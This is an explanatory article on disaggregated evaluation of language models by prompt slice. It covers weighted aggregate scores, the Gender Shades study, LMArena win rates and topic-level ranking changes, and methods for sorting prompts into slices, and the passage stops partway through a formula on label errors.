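# Disaggregated evaluation of language models by prompt slice

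## What is a prompt slice, and what does it mean to evaluate by slice?

Disaggregated evaluation means measuring an AI system's performance separately for different kinds of input or user, and reporting the separate results instead of one average. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to an input called a prompt, such as a question about tax law, a bug to fix or a poem to translate. Developers and outside testers usually compare language models by running them on a large collection of prompts and publishing one number for each model, often in a ranked table called a leaderboard. An evaluator who disaggregates publishes several numbers for each model, such as one for programming, one for mathematics and one for creative writing.

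A slice is a subset of the evaluation prompts, or of the users who sent them, that share a stated property. Examples include prompts that ask for computer code, prompts in Spanish, and prompts from users under 18. The evaluator has to state the property because others can't use a score without knowing which prompts it covers.

### The aggregate score is a weighted sum

Suppose an evaluator divides a test set into K slices that do not overlap and that together cover every prompt. Write s1 for the model's score on the first slice, s2 for its score on the second, and so on. The aggregate score S, the single number that goes on the leaderboard, is then

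S = w1·s1 + w2·s2 + ... + wK·sK, where w1 + w2 + ... + wK = 1.

Each w is a slice's weight, or how much that slice counts toward the aggregate score S. If a slice has a weight of 0.3 and the model's score on it rises by ten points, S rises by three.

Most published scores are plain averages over all the prompts, reported without a list of weights. A plain average still weights each slice by its share of the test set. If slice k holds n_k of the N prompts and the model answers a fraction s_k of those correctly, it has n_k·s_k correct answers in that slice. Adding these up over all the slices and dividing by N gives the formula above with w_k = n_k/N. Whoever collected the prompts therefore also chose the weights, usually without thinking of it as a choice.

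*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. A test set has 100 items, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. The system gets every item from group A right and every item from group B wrong, so its aggregate accuracy is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%. Aggregate accuracy alone does not distinguish this system from one that gets 90% of items right in both groups, even though the second system would be far more useful to members of group B.

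The overall score in this example depends on how the two groups are weighted. If the evaluator counts them equally, the system scores 50%. If the test set had held 99 items from A and one from B, it would have scored 99%. The slice scores are 100% and 0% in every case. They are worth reporting because a slice score does not depend on how many prompts of other kinds the evaluator collected. It is still subject to sampling noise, which is a serious problem with ten items.

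### Where the practice comes from

Reporting results by group began before machine learning researchers took an interest in it. Barocas and colleagues give the example of medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trial results to be reported separately by race, gender and age. Face-recognition researchers have reported performance by group since the early 2000s, using both demographic groups and photographic conditions such as pose and lighting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested commercial face-recognition systems for years using aggregate error rates before running its own disaggregated evaluation in 2019.

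The study that made the method widely known came a year before that. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify a face in a photograph as male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point clinical scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. They then computed error rates by gender, by skin type, and by the two crossed:

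| Error rate (%) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

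Companies quoting only the top row could have advertised accuracies of 88 to 94 percent. The lower rows matter more than the middle ones because a slice's score is an average over the smaller slices within it. Microsoft's 10.7% error rate for women averages over a rate of 20.8% for those with darker skin and 1.7% for those with lighter skin, so it describes neither group well. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test set but accounted for at least 61% of each program's errors.

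Differences between the photographs might have explained some of this, since the portraits from the African parliaments were generally lower in resolution and varied more in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were comparable in resolution to the European ones. On those portraits, Microsoft's program made errors only on darker-skinned women.

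The figures can also be used to check the weighted sum. The four crossed slices held 21.3%, 25.0%, 23.3% and 30.3% of the faces, in the order of the table. For Microsoft, 0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 comes to 6.3, the error rate in the top row. If IBM's four error rates are instead weighted by the make-up of IJB-A, an older US government test set in which darker-skinned women were 4.4% of the people and lighter-skinned men 59.4%, its aggregate error falls from 12.1% to about 5.1%, even though only the weights have changed. This assumes that IBM's program would have made errors at the same rates on IJB-A's less uniform photographs, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

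According to Barocas and colleagues, follow-up work found that *Gender Shades* had also pushed the three companies to address the disparities. One of the companies later stopped developing face-based systems, and another said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments.

### From groups of people to kinds of prompt

Barocas and colleagues define disaggregated evaluation in terms of "different groups of people". People who evaluate language models use the same method but mostly divide prompts instead of people. For example, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort prompts by topic in *Who Defines "Best"?* and compare models on each topic, without dividing the users. The face-recognition researchers who reported results by lighting were already slicing by a property of the input.

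One reason for the change is that a collection of prompts often comes with little or no information about the people who wrote them, while anyone can read a prompt and see that it is about chemistry. The two ways of slicing also group prompts differently. A nurse might ask a model about a drug interaction, a child's homework and a recipe. A slice of "nurses" would hold all three prompts, while a slice of "medical questions" would hold only the first, along with many prompts from people who are not nurses.

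The stakes also differ. A performance gap between groups of people is a fairness problem on its face, while a gap between kinds of prompt is mainly something for prospective users to take into account. But if a model is worse at sonnets than at debugging, that can become a fairness problem when one group of people sends most of the sonnet requests.

The difference that most affects the arithmetic is that prompt slices can overlap. In *Gender Shades*, each attribute put a face in only one category, so every face belonged to exactly one of the four crossed slices. Prompts usually get separate yes-or-no labels, so one prompt can belong to several slices. LMArena (2025), a public site for comparing models, released a large set of user conversations with tags for mathematics, creative writing, hard prompts and instruction following, as well as a separate marker for code. A request for a Python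 function that solves quadratic equations in under ten lines could reasonably get all of these labels except creative writing.

With overlapping slices, the shares of the test set no longer work as weights. Take 100 prompts, of which 50 involve code and 40 involve mathematics, with 20 involving both and 30 involving neither. The shares of the code slice, the mathematics slice and the remainder are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which sum to 1.2, and the plain average cannot be worked out from the three slice scores because the 20 shared prompts count twice. An evaluator can deal with this in a few ways:

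- Cross the labels, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. Here that gives four slices of 30 (code only), 20 (mathematics only), 20 (both) and 30 (neither). The number of slices doubles with each new label, though, so five yes-or-no labels already give 32, many of them nearly empty.
- Give each prompt a single label. Jung and colleagues did this by having software group the prompts into 400 clusters of similar topic, which they arranged under 53 broader categories and 8 very broad ones. The price is that the quadratic-equation prompt has to count as programming or as mathematics.
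- Leave the slices overlapping, report them side by side and do not add them up. This is fine as long as readers remember that a comparison between the code score and the mathematics score is partly a comparison of some prompts with themselves.

### Graded answers and pairwise votes

So far the slice score s has been the fraction of answers that are correct. Language model evaluations use two main kinds of data, and s means something different for each.

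In the simpler kind, graded answers, the evaluator marks each of the model's answers against a correct answer or another standard supplied by the test set. The slice score is the accuracy, the share of the slice's prompts that the model answered correctly. MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, works this way. Every model answers the same questions, and one model's accuracy does not depend on which other models took the test.

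Many prompts, such as a request for a wedding speech, have no correct answer to mark against. One alternative is to ask people which of two answers they prefer, and the best-known collection of such votes comes from LMArena. The site started in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and has been called Arena since January 2026. Its founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, chose comparisons over marks out of ten because asking each user which answer is better is much easier than getting a large and changing crowd to apply one grading standard consistently (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

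On LMArena, a user types in any prompt, and the site shows two models' answers to it without naming the models. The user votes for the better answer, "tie" or "both are bad", and can continue the conversation for a few turns before deciding. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the rankings, so that users cannot simply vote for a favourite company. By 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 427 models and 9,241,799 votes.

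The usual slice score for data like these is the win rate, the number of votes a model won in the slice divided by the number it won or lost. This leaves out ties and "both are bad" votes, which made up 27.5% of the 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 that Jung and colleagues analysed. About 98,000 votes remain. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of the same data for researchers, instead scores a win as 1, a tie as one half, and a loss or a "both are bad" as 0. A model with 40 wins, 30 losses, 20 ties and 10 "both are bad" votes has a win rate of 57% but an average score of 50% on the Stanford scale. Two win rates are comparable only if they were computed with the same treatment of ties.

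A model's win rate also depends on which models it is compared with. Chiang and colleagues report that in the early LMArena data, GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of its votes against an older version of GPT-4 and 90% against the much smaller Mistral 7B. Its overall win rate therefore depended on how often it was paired with each of them. LMArena's leaderboard corrects for this with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates a single strength for each language model from all the pairwise results.

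Win rates are relative, so they don't measure how well a model does on a slice in absolute terms. If every model fails at a slice, every model's accuracy is close to zero, but one model still wins each decided vote and the win rates still centre on 50%. A model with a win rate of 60% in mathematics and 52% in poetry was further ahead of its opponents in mathematics, but it may well be worse at mathematics than at poetry.

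When models are compared by votes, a model's overall win rate is the weighted sum of its win rates in non-overlapping slices, where each slice's weight is its share of that model's decided votes. Stanford AIMS Lab found that different pairs of models on LMArena almost never get the same prompt. Two models therefore face somewhat different mixtures of prompts, so their slice weights also differ somewhat. Bradley–Terry scores are not exact weighted sums of slice scores, but a slice with more votes still affects the overall result more.

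Visitors to Arena's site determine how much weight each slice carries. On the November 2026 leaderboard, Arena counted 3,086,586 votes under software and IT services, a third of the total. Nobody at the company had to decide that software should carry that much weight, and people disagree about whether anyone should decide this and, if so, who.

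## Why do evaluators report by slice, and how much do rankings change?

People use slice scores for at least five purposes: finding failures that an average hides, checking that different groups of users get equally good answers, choosing a model for a particular task, deciding what training data to collect, and monitoring a system after release. Different people do these jobs, and a slice that suits one can be useless to another.

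### Finding faults and deciding what to train on

Engineers who build a model use slices to diagnose its problems. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) describe giving a language model at the Chinese company Baidu further training on more text. Its scores improved on nearly every test but fell from about 47 to 25 on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning problems. The natural interpretation was that the new text had damaged the model's reasoning, and the fix would then have been to change the text.

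Li and colleagues label each test question by the information the model is given, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it, and the form the answer must take. When they split the BBH results by answer form, they noticed that the model often gave the correct answer but lost the point because it kept writing. A training setting had ignored the model's errors on the end-of-text marker, so the extra training did not teach it when to stop. Correcting the setting, with the same training text, raised the BBH score to 66, well above its starting level. The problem could not be seen in the aggregate score, though an engineer who read a few dozen of the failed answers would probably have found it too.

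People who assemble training data can also use these results, since a weak slice suggests what kind of examples to add. Li and colleagues did this for competition mathematics. But a low slice score can have causes other than missing data, as in the BBH case, where adding reasoning examples would have wasted effort.

### Checking that users get equally good answers

Developers, regulators and public bodies that buy AI systems have reason to ask whether a model serves some users worse than others. Win rates only compare models with each other, so finding this out requires graded answers. The gaps can be very large when groups of users ask about different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models got 79% of questions about daily life in the United States right, but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

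It is harder to measure a gap between people who want the same thing and word it differently. Comparing the prompts of native and non-native English speakers directly would not do, since the two groups may also ask for different things. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, got around this by holding the request fixed. They took real chatbot prompts written in Chinese and had a language model translate each one into several English versions, written at different levels of proficiency. The levels came from a marking scheme for the essays of English learners, which scores a text from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

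- content (relevance and depth of ideas)
- organisation
- vocabulary
- language use (grammar and sentence construction)
- mechanics (spelling, punctuation and the like)

This produced 190,911 English prompts, all requests for help with writing, such as drafting a message, editing a text or summarising an argument. Zhou and colleagues gave 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the same random sample of 5,000 prompts. Another language model graded the answers on a five-point scale. The grader also received a good translation of the original Chinese prompt, so it could judge each answer against what the user had meant to ask.

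More fluent prompts got better answers. Each extra point on a dimension of fluency was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality, depending on the dimension. Making a model ten times larger was associated with a rise of about 0.21. If the relationship is linear, a prompt at the top of the scale on one dimension would get an answer 0.12 to 0.42 points better than a prompt at the bottom, and the upper end of that range is twice the gain from the tenfold increase in model size. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but when a prompt was poorly organised or used a narrow vocabulary, the answer tended to have the same faults.

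I would trust the direction of this result more than its size.

 

Content had one of the larger effects, but a prompt that scores low on content gives the model less information about what the user wants, so a human assistant would do worse with it too. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of prompts with closely matched meanings, better organisation made almost no difference and better grammar was associated with worse answers, so it is unclear which parts of fluency matter. The prompts were simulations of how Chinese speakers write English, and the grader's scores agreed only moderately with those of two human annotators (a correlation of 0.55). The study also covers only the first reply. Users can follow up and get what they wanted in the end, though this takes extra effort.

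Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used multiple-choice questions, so they didn't need an AI grader. They used software to rewrite the questions with the grammar of six English dialects. For African American English, for example, the software changed "She is always studying" to "She always be studying". On yes-or-no questions from real Google searches, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from 87.7% in standard American English to 85.8% in African American English and 84.6% in Singaporean English.

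Their headline figure, a loss of up to about 20%, is much larger because it counts only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, which exaggerates the gap. Google's small Gemma 2B model scored 34.1% on MMLU in both standard and Singaporean English, yet it lost 21.6 points by the headline method. A model that weak gets many of its correct answers by luck. Rewording the questions changes which ones it guesses correctly, and the headline method counts the answers that went from right to wrong but not those that went from wrong to right. Comparing overall scores suggests a gap of a few points for the stronger models, all of which are now old.

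### Choosing a model and watching it after release

A company choosing a model for its product wants the best one for its own tasks and customers, and the overall ranking may not identify it. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) points out that models with similar LMArena scores can differ substantially in underlying strengths.

Rankings can differ between groups of users as well as between types of prompt. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Each participant sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then picked the better one. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged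 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it ranked second and tenth. Some of this movement is noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, but a company building a chat service for pensioners would still want the ranking for older users.

A product can also have several audiences at once. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided LMArena's votes into four groups by prompt language. On the pooled votes, their selection method chose a single model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the strongest on average but left a significant gap in some languages. They then looked for the choice with the best result in its worst language, and found a mixture of four models from different companies, each handling a share of the requests.

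After release, operators need per-slice scores to tell whether a change in the aggregate score comes from the model or from its users. Suppose a company's support chatbot gets 90% of its questions in English and 10% in Spanish, and answers 95% of the English ones and 80% of the Spanish ones correctly. Its aggregate score is 93.5%. If an update introduces a serious fault that cuts the Spanish score to 60%, the aggregate falls only to 91.5%, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation. If the model stays the same but Spanish questions grow to 30% of the total, the aggregate falls further, to 90.5%.

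### How rankings vary by topic on LMArena

The more model rankings differ between slices, the more slices matter for choosing a model. Jung and colleagues measured these differences in their 135,634 LMArena votes covering 53 models.

They first sorted the prompts by topic. To group them by what the user wanted rather than by shared words, they had a small OpenAI model describe each prompt in an English phrase or sentence of 12 to 20 words. Another model turned each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then grouped the embeddings into k clusters using k-means, a standard algorithm. It places k centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

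Jung and colleagues had to choose the number of clusters, k, themselves, and tried values from 100 to 600. More clusters gave more specific topics but left fewer votes in each, so the error margins of any two models were more likely to overlap. This likelihood rose almost linearly with k, so there was no natural stopping point, and they settled on 400 as a compromise. With 400 clusters, each model has an average of only about 13 votes per cluster, including ties.

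The researchers then used a more capable model, GPT-5.2, to group the 400 clusters into broader categories. They revised the grouping by hand, adding 10% of the higher-level categories and moving 13% of the clusters. The result has 53 mid-level categories, such as web front-end programming, under 8 top-level ones, such as software development. Each model averages about 97 votes per mid-level category, and most of the ranking results are at this level.

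Different choices in the procedure could have produced different categories. To check this, Jung and colleagues ran the procedure twice for each of six values of k and compared which prompts fell into the categories whose rankings differed most from the overall ranking, and which fell into those that differed least. The runs matched on 86% of prompts, compared with about 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the most and least divergent categories are not an accident of the clustering, but the check did not cover the categories in between.

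For each category, they ranked the models by win rate, leaving out ties and adjusting the rates for small samples, and compared the result with the overall ranking. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the number of places a model moves between the two rankings. Given a correlation and n = 53, the formula gives the typical size of a move, measured here as the square root of the average d².

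| Category | Rank correlation with overall ranking | Typical move (places) |
|---|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, server and storage | above 0.93 | under 6 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 | 11 |
| Web front-end | 0.70 | 12 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 | 14 |
| Two unrelated rankings | 0 | 22 |

The first row shows the three highest correlations and the next three rows show the lowest, so 51 of the 53 categories have a correlation of at least 0.76. The overall ranking is a reasonable first guess for most topics, but a poor one for data processing, where a typical model moves by about a quarter of the length of the ranking.

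Anthropic's Claude models account for much of the change in the data processing ranking. None of the eight in the dataset makes the overall top 20, but three are in the top five for this category. Jung and colleagues showed a language model the winning and losing answers and asked it why the winners had won. It cited Claude's correctness and precision with structured data. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because the model had been told which answers won and only had to supply a reason.

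A single model can also stand out in a category where the rest of the ranking changes less. The clearest case is minimax-m1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, which ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30, a win rate of 82%. Jung and colleagues tested such cases with a z-score, which divides the gap between a model's win rate in a category and its win rate elsewhere by the gap that chance would typically produce. The z-score for minimax-m1 in mathematics was above 8. Across all 2,809 combinations of 53 models and 53 categories, chance alone would probably produce a largest z-score of around 3.5 or 4, so luck is not a credible explanation for minimax-m1's result.

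Within mathematics, the model won 95% of its votes on algebra questions and 92% on advanced number theory. The z-score for number theory was only 4.16, and the largest z-score among the roughly 21,000 combinations of model and fine-grained cluster could be that high by chance. The number theory result is more convincing because the model had already shown a strength in mathematics as a whole.

Other large changes in rank are based on less evidence. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell furthest on prompts about political or historical disputes, dropping 16 places. There were 1,158 such prompts, or about 44 per model on average.

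### Noise and opponents

Even a ranking based on all the votes is uncertain. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) ranks OpenAI's o3 second in the same data, with a range from second to seventh. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that many apparent differences in rank within a slice were not statistically significant. An average mid-level category has only about a fiftieth of the votes, so the changes in engineering and home maintenance may be entirely noise, as may some of the changes in categories with moderate correlations. The data processing result is harder to dismiss as noise because three models from one company rose together.

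The other difficulty is that raw win rates don't adjust for the strength of a model's opponents. Suppose a model beats strong opponents 60% of the time and weak ones 80% of the time. If it meets both equally often, its win rate is 70%. If three-quarters of its opponents in some category are weak, its win rate there is 75%, and it may climb several places without being any better at the topic.

According to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026), LMArena favours pairs of models whose result should most reduce the uncertainty in its scores. This makes the pairing uneven, so two models' overall win rates are not strictly comparable. But as the paper describes it, the choice of pair does not depend on the user or the prompt. A given model should therefore meet roughly the same mix of opponents in every category, apart from chance and any drift in topics over the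 three months. This makes uneven pairing a better explanation for an odd overall rank than for a jump in one category.

Some further evidence supports the two main cases. The opponent-adjusted ranking in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* has no Claude model in its first nine places, which is consistent with the family's low overall position in the raw win rates. Jung and colleagues had two language models check the answers to mathematical problems with a definite solution, and minimax-m1 came fourth for accuracy. A model's opponents don't affect whether its answers are correct, so minimax-m1's strength in mathematics looks real, even if first place slightly overstates it.

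Haghtalab and colleagues also ranked the models separately in 20 of LMArena's own prompt categories, this time adjusting for opponents. The best model still depended on the category. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall leader, came first in 10 categories, an earlier preview of it came first in 2, and five other models led the remaining 8. Neither minimax-m1 nor any Claude model reached the top two in any category. Haghtalab and colleagues identify the categories only by number, however, so readers cannot tell whether any of them matches Jung and colleagues' data processing or mathematics category.

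## How are slices fixed in advance, and how are prompts sorted into them?

With fixed slices, the evaluator decides which prompts belong in each slice before readers see any results. Readers need to know these rules to interpret a score for a slice such as "mathematics". *Chatbot Arena Categories*, by Li, Chiang and colleagues, reports that LMArena counts a request to differentiate a function as mathematics, but not a request to explain what a derivative is.

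### Where fixed slices come from

The easiest slices to use are the parts that a benchmark already has. MMLU's exam questions come sorted by subject, so anyone who runs the test can report virology and philosophy scores separately.

Most slices used in practice are of this easily computed kind. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site where people share evaluation results. Their slice counts add up to 282. Of these, 124 used labels that came with the data, such as subject or language, 109 used a simple calculation such as text length, and 46 used text matching, for example to find questions with "what" or "how". Only 3 used anything more elaborate. Yet the problems researchers suspect in a model often don't match such labels. Yang and colleagues cite a set of 41 behaviour tests for language software and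 judge that, for 32 of them, it would be hard to write a program that picks out the relevant texts. One example is texts in which the author's opinion should count for more than other people's. Published slices therefore reflect what was easy to compute as well as what evaluators wanted to know.

Subject and skill tags take more work because somebody has to add them. Li and colleagues at Baidu tagged questions from sixteen benchmarks, so a slice can include questions from different benchmarks, such as all those that require combining evidence from several places in a text. Language is easier to tag because software can usually recognise it. LMArena uses a program called Polyglot for this. LMArena's 2025 data cover more than 100 languages, with English making up slightly over half.

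Safety testers may slice by type of risk. HateCheck, a set of 3,728 comments for testing hate speech detectors, has a slice for each of seven groups that the comments are about. Yang and colleagues report that a popular detector correctly classified 79% of the comments about women but only 47% of those about disabled people.

Evaluators can also define groups of users in advance. Petrova and colleagues defined 22 groups by country, age, ethnicity and politics, and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each. Like prompt slices, these groups overlap, and a Hispanic Democrat aged 18 to 34 could take part in three. Evaluators often know little about users, and Barocas and colleagues point out that guessing someone's race or gender from observable traits can be wrong and imposes a label on them. Arena's occupational leaderboards avoid this problem by ranking models on prompts associated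 with an occupation, regardless of who wrote them.

A slice can combine any of these properties. Scale Labs combined users' professions with the subjects of their prompts and found that 61% of medical professionals' prompts about medicine and 51% of legal professionals' prompts about law were highly difficult. One of the Baidu slices combines four properties: the model must read a whole passage, answer a question about it, combine evidence from different parts, and match the reference answer exactly.

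### Ten tags and 1,024 combinations

Crossing properties soon uses up the data, as the overlapping tags on LMArena's prompts show. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* works with ten yes-or-no tags from the site's 2025 text data. Three of them describe the task: code, mathematics and creative writing. The other seven come from LMArena's checklist for a hard prompt:

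- specificity
- domain knowledge
- complexity
- problem-solving
- creativity
- technical accuracy
- real-world application

Ten yes-or-no tags allow 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. The version of the data that Stanford AIMS Lab released has 128,287 votes on 53 models, or about 125 votes per combination. Each vote involves two models, so each model averages fewer than five votes per combination.

The votes are also spread very unevenly. In LMArena's recent data, about 26% of prompts involve code, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics. Half of the 1,024 combinations contain at least two of those three tags. If the tags were unrelated, only about 5% of prompts would have two or more of them, leaving an average of around 13 votes for each of these 512 combinations, or half a vote per model. Code and mathematics probably occur together more often than chance would predict, and mathematics and creative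 writing less often, but no plausible overlap would give most of these combinations many votes.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking* handles the shortage by giving each model a baseline and one adjustment per tag, so it estimates 11 numbers per model instead of 1,024. This assumes that the adjustments can be added together. If a model did well on code and on mathematics but failed at mathematical code, the estimates would not show that failure.

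### Design choices, and what they allow an evaluator to conclude

Choosing the slices is only one of the decisions behind a disaggregated evaluation. Barocas and colleagues group the decisions under six questions:

- Why evaluate? The aim may be to show that a gap exists or to find its cause. It may also concern particular people in the past, as when the newsroom ProPublica examined the risk scores that the COMPAS software had given to actual defendants, or anyone who might use the system later.
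- Who does it, and which groups do they compare? Developers know their system's components and intended uses. Outsiders may be more credible, especially if the results are embarrassing, but they can usually see only what goes in and what comes out.
- When? Before release, a developer can still hold the system back. Outsiders mostly test products that are already on sale.
- What do they test? It can be a whole product or one component. Someone who tests a face-identification program only on photographs in which another program has already detected a face will miss every failure of detection. A chatbot with a filter that blocks some prompts before they reach the model raises the same issue.
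- Where? A laboratory test is cheaper. A test in real use also captures the behaviour of the people who operate the system.
- How? Evaluators have to find or build a dataset, and decide what to do about other differences between the groups, such as lighting in photographs.

The "why" question also covers whether the evaluation is confirmatory or exploratory, the distinction that matters most when reading a table of slice scores. A confirmatory evaluation tests a hypothesis stated beforehand and is meant to give conclusive evidence. It needs enough data on each group, in roughly equal amounts, and must account for everything else that could affect performance. An exploratory evaluation has no such requirements, and its results are hypotheses to test later.

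Barocas and colleagues think confirmatory evaluations are so hard to design that most of the well-known disaggregated evaluations are best understood as exploratory. *Gender Shades*, for instance, did not account for age, facial expression, hairstyle or glasses.

An analysis can be exploratory even when every slice is fixed in advance. Jung and colleagues found minimax-m1's strength in mathematics by searching their topic categories for models that stood out. To confirm that strength, an evaluator would state it as a hypothesis and collect new votes on mathematical prompts. This extra step matters because searching many slices produces false alarms. If a model is equally good at everything and an evaluator tests 20 separate slices at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one looks significantly different is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

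### Sorting by metadata, keywords and human labels

Once the slices are defined, each prompt has to be sorted into the right ones. Using existing metadata avoids new labeling work, but the metadata was created for another purpose. Yang and colleagues used Amazon reviews labeled by product category and warned that categories such as clothes and sports overlap in meaning. A review of running shorts could belong to both but carry only one label.

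Keyword rules take only a little more effort. LMArena finds code prompts by looking for code blocks, the names of programming languages and typical commands. The rule also checks the models' responses, so a prompt can enter the code slice because a model answered with code. LMArena also offers a ranking that excludes votes in which a model refused to respond, which it detects by looking for phrases such as "I can't assist". This ranking can't show that a model refuses too often, because it leaves out the prompts on which such a model does worst.

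Keywords work poorly for ideas that people express in many ways. In a set of hotel reviews, Yang and colleagues found that searching for "location" caught only 6% of the reviews about location. They read 30% of those reviews and added terms such as "walk", "far from" and "neighborhood", which raised the figure to 65%. That is probably an overestimate, since the reviews they tested the rule on included some they had used to tune it.

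People can apply subtler criteria, but they are expensive and miss things too. Yang and colleagues estimated that paying crowdworkers to label 6,000 online comments for one slice would cost $432.

### Sorting with a language model

The usual alternative now is to have a language model apply a written criterion to every prompt. LMArena does this for creative writing, with a checklist that includes originality and emotional or artistic expression. A request for a thank-you email does not qualify unless it asks for something more creative, such as humorous sarcasm. By 2024 the site had over two million prompts, far too many to sort by hand.

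SemSlicer, the tool that Yang and colleagues built, turns this into a general method. The user supplies a dataset and a criterion, which can be a single word such as "Muslim". The most accurate automatic version then works as follows:

1. SemSlicer turns the criterion into a yes-or-no question: "Is the text related to Muslim?"
2. It picks eight varied texts from the dataset, and a strong language model answers the question for each.
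3. A smaller, cheaper model receives the question and the eight worked examples along with each text in the dataset, and answers yes or no. The texts with a "yes" form the slice.

Users can also edit the question themselves, with suggestions from the strong model.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices with known members. They measured precision, the share of the texts it selected that belong in the slice, and recall, the share of the slice's texts that it selected. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. Average F1 was 63.0% with the bare question, 71.6% with the eight examples, and 75.9% when one of the researchers also edited the question.

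Results varied widely between slices. With the best settings, F1 was 97% for HateCheck comments about trans people and 11% for comments about men in CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which only 2.5% were about men. Errors in the human labels used as the reference may explain some of the shortfall. The researchers, who were evaluating their own tool, reread 40 texts that the labels counted as wrongly included and judged that 24 did belong, such as comments mentioning "church" for the Christian slice.

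Slicing 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $1.70 without human editing and up to $9.56 with it, and took about 15 minutes on two graphics cards. These figures are out of date because the models used, GPT-4 Turbo as the strong model and Flan-T5 XXL as the small one, are long out of date.

In a case study, one researcher wanted to know how well language models' judgements matched those of different groups of people, and asked SemSlicer for a slice on gender. Many of the texts in it merely contained words like "she". After reading them, the researcher realised that their real interest was power imbalance, and SemSlicer produced new slices in seven minutes. These were more useful, and one suggested that the model matched millennials best on texts about age and power. That finding is exploratory, because the researcher changed the criterion after looking at the data.

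Later tools make this kind of revision easier. *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* describes a 2025 editor in which users write notes on the documents and the model's outputs, and a language model turns them into a better instruction.

Other researchers have tried to make the labelling step, which they call a semantic filter, cheaper. *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (2026) defines a semantic filter as the set of all rows in a table for which a particular language model returns "true" for a particular written criterion. Running a large model on every row is expensive, so newer systems first use a cheaper model to give each text a score between 0 and 1. They reject texts that score below a lower cut-off, accept those above an upper one, and send the rest to the large model. They choose the cut-offs using a small sample that the large model has already labelled.

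*Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared four such systems on ten tasks, measuring accuracy as agreement with the large model. If the smaller model handles a share g of the texts on its own and agrees with the large model on a share q of those, overall agreement is 1 − g(1 − q). With g = 0.9 and q = 0.97, overall agreement is 97.3%, and only a tenth of the texts go to the large model, not counting the sample used to set the cut-offs.

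However, a filter can meet an overall accuracy target and still fail on a small slice. If 2% of prompts belong to a slice, a filter that rejects every prompt agrees with the large model 98% of the time but returns an empty slice. Hou and colleagues therefore recommend checking quality separately for texts inside and outside the slice.

### What wrong labels do to a slice score

Suppose a slice contains n prompts according to its labels, but only a share p of them truly belong. This p is the precision. Let s_in be the model's accuracy on prompts that belong to the slice and s_out its accuracy on those that don't. If labelling errors have nothing to do with whether the model answers correctly, the expected number of correct answers is p·n·s_in from the true members and (1 − p)·n·s_out from the intruders. Dividing by n gives

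measured score = p·s_in + (1 − p)·s_out.

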